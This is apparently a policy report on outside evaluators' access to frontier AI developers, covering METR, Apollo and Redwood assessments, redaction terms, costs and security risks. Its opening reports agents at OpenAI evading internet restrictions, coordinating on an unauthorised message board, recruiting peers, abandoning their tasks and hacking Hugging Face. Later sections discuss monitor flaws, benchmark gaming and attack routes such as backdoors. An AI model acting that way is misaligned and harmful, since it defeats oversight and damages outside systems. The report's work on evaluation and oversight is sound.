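In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got round the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July and August, METR staff members Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) explains that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

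OpenAI also published its own report on the incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, read both and found that OpenAI's mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. The outsiders' report went much further into what the agents had done:

- About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.
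- No central agent was directing them. Each had its own task, which it set aside, and together they worked out a hierarchy and rules for cooperating.
- Many wrote that they wanted to help the other agents. There were also cases of recruitment and peer pressure.

Tests of a finished model would have shown almost none of this, because it required hundreds of agents that could communicate with each other, and the evidence was in OpenAI's records. Greenblatt's main conclusion was that nobody has a good way to understand or oversee the aims of such large groups of agents.

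The investigators had less access than OpenAI's staff. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too little time to read the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had produced in under a week. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 3,900 a day, or one every seven or eight seconds of an eight-hour day. The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

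The lack of access to the model matters most for the account of the agents' motives, so the report is better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. An agent that wrote about helping its peers may have been giving its real reason or repeating what others on the board had written. With access to the model, the investigators could have recreated the situation, removed the messages about helping, and seen whether the agent still joined. Apollo and OpenAI ran that kind of test when they edited o3's reasoning.

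### The same question at two depths

METR has examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research twice, once mainly from documents and once with data and interviews. For the first review, METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and some non-public material. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and whose questions were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

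METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR could tell from documents that Anthropic's argument was weak, but it had no better internal data to replace the survey.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic offered, which includes training metrics, the computing power used for different kinds of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

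METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

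Some of this depended on being inside the company. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff and could start speeding up their work. That can be well before the public release, and some models are never released publicly.

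The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on this.

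METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it gave readers little sense of how close the figure was to two.

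This access also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. An ordinary pre-release evaluator with API access, by contrast, can put its own questions to the model.

| Assessment | People | Time | Approximate working days | Main limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 | Covered only some monitoring and security systems |
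| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | 3 | 6 days on site | 18 | No queries to the model; no direct access to infrastructure data |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | 140 | Anthropic could decline requests; METR did not try unreleased models |

### What the chief executives promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic was committing to this immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors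 whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Sam Altman pledged employee-like access at OpenAI the same day. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea. They describe only Amodei's promise as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than what the chief executives had promised, because a company could fulfil it by hiring an independent evaluator and giving it only API access.

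### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase of assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a research lab, had published its own proposal for embedded assessments, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, says the assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

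Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. Six Apollo people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days in total, more than three times what METR spent on its autumn assessment at Anthropic. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors.

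Apollo largely chose these questions itself. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, lists four claims that any developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect reasoning about it. The agreement covers the same four claims. But OpenAI still influences where Apollo looks for answers, because it selects the models and checkpoints that Apollo can examine in the first stage.

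METR and OpenAI divide control in a similar way. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI chose the run and agreed to the access, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits. Its access includes checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training tasks, and reports from the monitoring system. OpenAI also says it has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring.

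Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training by studying models' internals. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI is getting the help but thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it would be a mistake to count Goodfire as a fourth inspector comparable to METR or Apollo.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what behaviour training rewards and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and say which questions it couldn't assess. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement.

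A separate rule covers conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test to meet a launch date. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees misremember things and may speak more freely if their remarks won't be published. But test records would probably show only that the test didn't happen. The engineer's account might be the only evidence of the reason, in which case OpenAI could keep the reason out of the report by declining to confirm it.

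Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that their terms don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as carrying out the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from that stronger commitment, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something better. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

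OpenAI's account and Mowshowitz's criticism can both be right, and he partly acknowledges this by calling OpenAI's claim about the Accord plausible. OpenAI now has the independent evaluators the Accord calls for, but whether it has kept Altman's promise depends on what "employee-like" means. OpenAI could reply that its own employees don't see everything either, since large companies restrict access to sensitive projects. The fairer comparison is with an OpenAI safety researcher investigating the same question, and the phrase "some of the same internal resources" suggests that researcher could see more. The four-month limit is weaker evidence of a broken promise, because Altman doesn't appear to have promised permanent access and OpenAI calls this a first phase.

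### Anthropic's agreement

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team. They also have company hardware and a place to work. This arrangement comes much closer than OpenAI's agreements to what both chief executives promised, because it defines METR's access by comparison with that of a particular group of employees. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

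Press reports emphasized different publication terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave open how much readers will be able to see after redaction.

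The autumn assessment gives some idea of the October agreement's terms, though the two may differ because the assessment began two months before the announcement. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Almost everything evaluators learn by working inside a company is non-public, so this right was very broad. Anthropic used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

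METR was partly protected because it could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

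Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on much the same grounds. The explanation is plausible here because any rival would benefit from an account of what speeds up research at a leading lab. It would be less convincing for a report on whether staff had followed a safety rule.

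There is also evidence that Anthropic didn't use its right to suppress unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same redaction terms, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have blocked that second finding. Cotra, giving her own reading of her METR colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A review published under these terms still has less effect on observers than an open report, because in the signalling example a damaging finding hurts an uncommitted firm only if people hear it and believe it.

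OpenAI's redaction terms with Apollo are better on paper than those METR had in the autumn, even though Apollo's access is narrower. They allow redaction of confidential information, rather than of anything non-public, and explicitly rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. The terms have not yet been tested on a finished report.

| Term | Anthropic and METR, from October | OpenAI and Apollo, from November |
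|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Nearly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant data, records and staff |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models subvert their developer, and whether it would notice |
| Veto over conclusions | None | None for unfavourable findings |
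| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence |

Gyges argues that the arrangement fails as a check on Anthropic because METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

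The November reports are some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it, because METR disputed the company's position on its own threshold and told readers how much it had removed. METR can inform the public, which is useful, but it has no authority to make Anthropic do anything. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor for writing an unwelcome report, but Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore implies more than Anthropic can provide by itself.

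### "Access is not evidence"

In September, less than two weeks after the pledges, Brookings objected that a developer can let evaluators into every meeting and still leave the public with nothing it can use to judge whether the models are safe. It therefore asks how to make the evaluators' results useful.

Evaluators may not know how to draw conclusions from what they see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can audit a company because there are settled rules for what its accounts should contain. AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model can do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy,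 also said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Cotra also objects to relying on the evaluator's opinion. If a trusted group looks at secret material and announces that the risk is low, other researchers can't find its mistakes or develop better standards from its work. Six weeks after she wrote this, METR, where she works, had to ask readers of its acceleration report for that kind of trust.

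In an invented example, two readers both start with even odds that a company has crossed a danger threshold, and an evaluator then announces that it has. The first reader thinks the evaluator would say so 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it weren't, so by Bayes' rule should now put the probability at 80 per cent. The second, who shares Gyges's doubts, thinks the figures are 60 and 40, and ends at 60 per cent. The two might come to agree if the evaluator published its evidence and they could examine it. But if it can publish only the verdict, each will believe it about as much as they already trusted the evaluator.

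In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research accepts much of the objection, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposes that the developer state specific safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. This gives the evaluators a definite question to answer and makes it harder for either side to present a collection of observations as reassurance.

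But some claims are much easier to test than others. A single clear case would refute the claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use, but no number of clean logs could prove it. The claim that training did not reward subversion is even harder to test, because evaluators would first have to agree on what counts as subversion in thousands of training tasks. Apollo's method also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought to make a claim about. The agents' message board at OpenAI might have been one of these before the Hugging Face incident. That is a good reason to let evaluators investigate freely as well as test fixed claims.

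Charnock and colleagues answer the objection mainly through the terms of the assessment. They recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every three months, covering the scope, findings, supporting evidence, limitations and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions were material to its conclusions. The developer would also have to give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing any request for access.

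METR's autumn assessment only partly met this standard. METR disclosed which redactions mattered, but Anthropic had a broad right to redact. More frequent reports might not have helped if Anthropic had removed the most informative evidence from each one. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that each passage it redacts could help a rival or an attacker. In disputed cases, a second evaluator with the same clearance could read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on a single organisation's reading of the evidence.

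Evidence can also reach the right people without becoming public. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that Congress ask for the full report. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and eventually to a government body if that fails. They also want each developer to make a senior employee accountable for its response and to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan for carrying them out. Evaluators still inside the company three months later could check whether it had followed the plan.

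## What each level costs, and which costs depend on what there is to hide

Outside evaluation uses a developer's staff time and computing power, exposes the developer to theft and leaks, and may delay a release or reveal something embarrassing. Not all of these burdens rise steadily with each level of access, and only some are heavier for a developer that neglects its promises.

### Staff time and computing power

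Developers don't appear to have published what outside evaluations cost them, so the available figures are indirect. The best figure for computing power comes from a theft in March 2026, when someone stole METR's key to a developer's public models and ran up about $600,000 of usage in three weeks. METR says it failed to notice partly because its own evaluations use so much computing power, so legitimate testing may cost a comparable amount, although METR also blames gaps in its usage dashboard. The developer had given METR the credits for free, and the usage probably cost the developer less than the price it charges customers.

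The evaluators' salaries may cost the developer nothing. METR is funded by donations and accepts only access and free use of models from the companies it assesses. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. The same page lists a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, which took about 30 working days in total. That is twice as long as METR's first test at Anthropic but far less than the roughly 500 days Apollo plans to spend at OpenAI.

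There seem to be no published figures for the hours that developers' staff put in. Charnock and colleagues list what employee-like access may require: vetting, company devices, supervised workspaces and escorts to sensitive systems. Much of this resembles what a company does for any new employee. Interviews take less staff time. Even at two hours each, the fifteen or so that METR held at Anthropic would have taken about four working days. Both sides also pay for lawyers. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate its pilot risk assessment with four developers, but its fees are not public.

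Black-box testing takes few enough resources that OpenAI has supported it on early checkpoints since GPT-4. White-box access needs a secure system or room, and experienced staff to set it up. Employee-like access probably takes the most staff time, because it may continue for months or years. California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and an embedded assessment could also supply evidence for these summaries.

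### How RUSI scores the security risks

The fullest comparison of security risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and staff from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates eight types of access against eight security risks. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The matrix leaves 17 of the 64 combinations unrated because they don't apply.

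| Type of access | High ratings | Medium | Low | Where the high ratings fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | 1 | 4 | 2 | Jailbreaks |
| Reading the model's internals | 2 | 4 | 0 | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | 4 | 3 | 0 | Tampering; jailbreaks; harmful use; access that outlasts the evaluation |
| System prompt and settings | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |
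| Training data | 2 | 3 | 1 | Rebuilding the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | 1 | 3 | 2 | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connected systems | 1 | 1 | 0 | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 2 | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the evaluation |

Hurel and colleagues draw four main conclusions. Every type of access carries some risk, so even black-box testing needs protection. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make the other risks worse, so developers should make evaluators' accounts expire automatically. Someone who wants to copy a model would look for its training data, while someone who wants to get past its safeguards would learn more from test results.

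They also call prompting and evaluation data the least risky types overall, but their ratings don't support this well. Each of the two types has one high rating, while access to the system prompt and settings has none.

The ratings are explicitly indicative. They describe how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much it would harm the developer. They also don't account for what the public can already do. Prompting is rated high because it allows jailbreaks, but millions of customers can already prompt a released model, so a few evaluators add very little risk. The matrix also has no row for interviews, meetings or internal messages, so it can't be used to score employee-like access as a whole.

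Giving an evaluator a copy of the weights carries the most obvious risk, because the developer can't take the copy back. Hurel and colleagues cite the example of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

### METR's two security incidents

Attackers have also targeted an evaluator directly. In August 2026, METR disclosed two incidents from earlier that year and said it believed no sensitive information had been accessed in either. Before publishing its account, METR shared it with several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their comments.

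The first was the theft of the key in March. A METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in an AI-written program on the server silently switched off the login check, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the system and asked one of the agents for its key. The key worked only on public models, so the thief gained free computing power but no secrets.

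In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only material about non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed that part of the site too, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

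METR already had fairly strict precautions, which METR (2026) described in February, a month before the theft. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those working on its evaluation can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. These rules may have limited the damage in March, since the careless researcher had no sensitive access, but they didn't keep sensitive outputs out of the exposed database. After the incidents METR hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and added spending alerts to its keys where it could.

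Both incidents involved METR's own systems or a researcher's personal server. An evaluator working in the developer's offices and on its computers doesn't need to send a key over the internet or keep transcripts elsewhere. Employee-like access may therefore put the model at less risk than a remote connection that allows fine-tuning.

It puts trade secrets at more risk, because an evaluator may overhear a conversation about a new training method and can't forget what they heard. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally pass on such knowledge. One remedy is a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a rival. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

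### Delay

Testing an unreleased model can delay its launch if the developer waits for the results, and longer tests increase that risk. Testing a public product causes no delay, and embedded evaluators can do most of their work while development continues. Delay therefore probably costs developers the most at the levels in between, from black-box to white-box testing before release. Developers don't seem to have published what a week's wait costs them.

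Going without outside evaluators can also cause delays. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI might have avoided some of that disruption if outsiders had found the gaps in its controls earlier.

A firm that is racing its rivals loses more from each week of waiting, but it isn't necessarily less committed. The invented example of signalling shows why assuming that it is matters. In the example, being believed is worth 10, and granting access to raw reasoning and a safeguard-free version costs a committed firm 2.3 and an uncommitted one 5.6, so both grant it. If access also requires a three-week wait, and each week costs the committed firm 1 and the uncommitted firm 3 because it is racing, the totals become 5.3 and 14.6, and only the committed firm grants access.

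But suppose the committed firm is the one with a rival close behind. Its total is 11.3, while the uncommitted firm's is only 8.6. The committed firm refuses and the uncommitted firm accepts, so observers who treat waiting as a sign of commitment misjudge both. Willingness to wait is good evidence of commitment only when observers know how much each firm had to lose by waiting.

### The chance of a damaging finding

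Evaluators who get inside a company will probably find something wrong, even if the company takes safety seriously. In exercises at Anthropic in March and, with Redwood, at OpenAI in the autumn, METR found new weaknesses in both companies' systems for monitoring AI agents. At Anthropic, changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify the agents' activity, making the system much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure.

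A flaw like this embarrasses committed and uncommitted firms equally, but a committed firm places more value on learning about it and fixing it. The difference between the firms is much larger if the evaluator finds records showing that managers knew about the flaw and told the public that the system worked. A committed firm may have many bugs but should have few such records.

Published criticism can also lead to improvements that outsiders can see. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so it released an updated review covering those changes alongside its original review.

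Findings can also create legal trouble. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator's records could be subject to similar orders. Findings that a contract keeps out of a public report may therefore still end up in court. No one has published an estimate of the fines, lost customers or reputational damage that any evaluator's finding has caused a developer.

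### Which firm pays more

The costs of staff time, computing power and leaks are mostly the same for committed and uncommitted firms. However, a leak of internal documents would do more harm to a firm whose documents contradict its promises. The cost of delay depends on competition. The main cost that falls harder on firms that neglect their promises is the expected cost of a finding, because it depends on what there is to find.

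The table applies this to each level. Its entries are judgements based on evidence in this and earlier sections, not measurements, and they assume that the evaluator can publish its findings.

| Level | Staff and computing power | Security exposure | Delay | Chance of a damaging finding | Who pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Almost none | Almost none beyond what customers pose | None | Low | Both about the same |
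| Black-box access before release | Low | Low; an unreleased product may leak | Up to several weeks | Low to moderate | The firm in a closer race |
| Safeguard-free version and raw chain of thought | Low if the version already exists | Moderate; dangerous answers, distillation | Up to several weeks | Moderate | The uncommitted firm, slightly |
| Grey-box access | Moderate; fine-tuning needs a secure service | Low for token probabilities, high for fine-tuning | Several weeks | Moderate; hidden abilities | The uncommitted firm, slightly |
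| White-box access | High | Very high if the evaluator holds the weights, lower through a secured system | Several weeks or more | Moderate; mostly flaws in the model | The uncommitted firm, slightly |
| Employee-like access | High and continuing | Lower for the model, high for trade secrets | Little, if work runs alongside development | High; includes broken promises | The uncommitted firm, clearly |

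White-box access burdens a developer as much as employee-like access in most of these respects, but it is less useful for telling the two kinds of firm apart. An evaluator learns about the model by studying its activations, but even a careful company can train a badly flawed model by accident. Reading incident reports and questioning staff shows the evaluator how the company behaves. A developer that offers its weights but not its records accepts a serious security risk without revealing much about its conduct.

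### If secure tools make deep access cheap

Secure enclaves, standard contracts and better monitoring could eventually make deep access inexpensive. Granting it could still signal commitment, because exposure would still cost more for a firm with more to hide. Suppose better tools cut the fixed cost of employee-like access in the example from 4 to 1, while the chance of exposure stays at 80 per cent. Access then costs a committed firm 1.8 and an uncommitted one 10.6. The uncommitted firm still refuses, and the committed firm is better off than before.

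If the fixed cost falls to zero, however, the uncommitted firm's cost is 9.6, just below its gain of 10, so it lets the evaluators in. Exposure alone can separate committed firms from uncommitted ones only if its chance is above 83 per cent in this example. Cheaper tools may also raise that chance, because evaluators can examine more on the same budget. But they could lower it too. A system that returns only results the developer has approved would be cheap and secure, but might hide exactly what an evaluator needs to see.

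Access with less risk of leaks would also make refusals more informative. At present a respectable firm can plausibly say that it refuses because it is worried about leaks. The more completely a tool removes that worry, the harder it is to explain a refusal except by what the evaluators might find. But Charnock and colleagues point out that these tools are still inefficient for very large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

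### Rich firms and small ones

A rich firm can afford things that a small committed one can't, so observers might mistake wealth for commitment. Whether they do depends on whether expenses or exposure deter uncommitted firms. Suppose a rich uncommitted firm feels expenses only a quarter as much as the firm in the example. Employee-like access then costs it 1 in expenses and 9.6 in expected exposure, for a total of 10.6. That is still too high to be worthwhile, so being rich doesn't help it pass as committed.

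Wealth does help an uncommitted firm if the signal relies on spending. The earlier requirement to pay 5 towards a public testing laboratory kept the ordinary uncommitted firm out, but the total would feel like only 5.35 to a rich uncommitted firm, which would gladly accept. Wealth can also reduce exposure itself, for instance if a large company's lawyers negotiate broader redaction rights.

A small firm, by contrast, may have to refuse access it can't afford, even if it is committed. Shared contract templates and donation-funded evaluators that charge nothing would help.

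A small firm may not find a willing evaluator at any price. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to draw the few qualified evaluators away from research and other evaluations. If evaluators work mostly with the largest developers, a small firm may have no outside evaluators even though it never refused any.

### Exposing the firms that volunteer

Charnock and colleagues raise a more troubling objection. As long as access is voluntary, well-intentioned developers take on extra legal and reputational risk that developers who keep evaluators out avoid. This could discourage developers from taking part or lead them to offer shallower access.

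The risk is real because the public learns about flaws only where somebody has looked. Suppose six in ten developers have a serious flaw in their monitoring. Evaluators find one at the first company, which fixes it and lets them publish the finding. A second company lets no evaluators in, so it still has a 60 per cent chance of an unfixed flaw. A customer who reads the finding and moves to the second company is probably making a mistake, but the first company still loses the customer. In the signalling example, a committed firm stops granting employee-like access once it expects guaranteed exposure to cost it more than 7.5. Observers could push it past that point by treating every published flaw as a scandal.

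Charnock and colleagues reply that developers must largely accept this risk, since assessments can't provide assurance without the possibility of bad news. They suggest letting the developer correct factual errors, publish a response and report later on what it has fixed. These measures should help a committed firm most, because it will have fixes to report. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. These are much riskier for the signal, because an uncommitted firm could invite evaluators in, leave if they found anything serious, and bear little more than the fixed costs. An exit clause would be tolerable only if the evaluator could announce that the developer had used it.

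Joint assessments are a better remedy, because a firm has less reason to fear a list of weaknesses if its main rivals are in the same report. METR's pilot in early 2026 examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and METR reported that, apart from any redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A law would go further by making audits mandatory. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Careless developers can no longer avoid scrutiny by declining an audit, though accepting one no longer sets a developer apart. A developer could still show commitment by granting more than the law requires, such as letting evaluators choose which records to read.

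## Which developers have granted which levels

Observers can judge a grant of access only by comparing it with what other developers have granted and what the law requires, and the public record of both is incomplete. In the table below, "not granted" means that a developer or an evaluator has said or clearly implied that evaluators did not get that kind of access. "Not disclosed" means that public documents don't show whether they did, so the developer may have granted it privately. The November 2025 column uses findings from the Future of Life Institute, which surveyed developers and read their technical reports.

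### The record, firm by firm

| Developer | November 2025 | Deepest access on record by December 2026 | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pre-release snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, through an API | Employee-like access for six METR staff (October 2026) | Not disclosed: whether the 2025 evaluators had versions without safeguards |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 with filters disabled, and a helpful-only or base version | Some checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff (November 2026) | Not granted: queries to the model in the Hugging Face investigation (July and August 2026) |
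| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro with filters disabled | Its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and non-public information (February and March 2026) | Not granted in 2025: a helpful-only version. Not disclosed: employee-like access |
| Meta | Not disclosed | The same as Google DeepMind (February and March 2026) | Not disclosed: employee-like access |
| xAI | A helpful-only or base version of Grok 4 | The same version (November 2025) | Not disclosed: who the evaluators were |
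| Z.ai | A helpful-only or base version of GLM-4.6 | The same version (November 2025) | Not disclosed: which tests used that version |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Published weights, which METR tested without the company (2025) | Not disclosed: any access before release |
| Alibaba | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed: every level |

The entries for xAI and the Chinese developers are at least a year old, and these companies may have granted more since.

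OpenAI's survey answers are the easiest to check because the company named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, any of which could contradict its account. It said that the longest continuous access before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. Z.ai named one evaluator, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry and tested "general safety issues". xAI and Google DeepMind named no evaluators.

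The answers also cover terms that affect what evaluators can do with their access:

- **Limits on use.** Google DeepMind and xAI gave evaluators higher limits than customers but still capped the number of queries. Z.ai set no limit.
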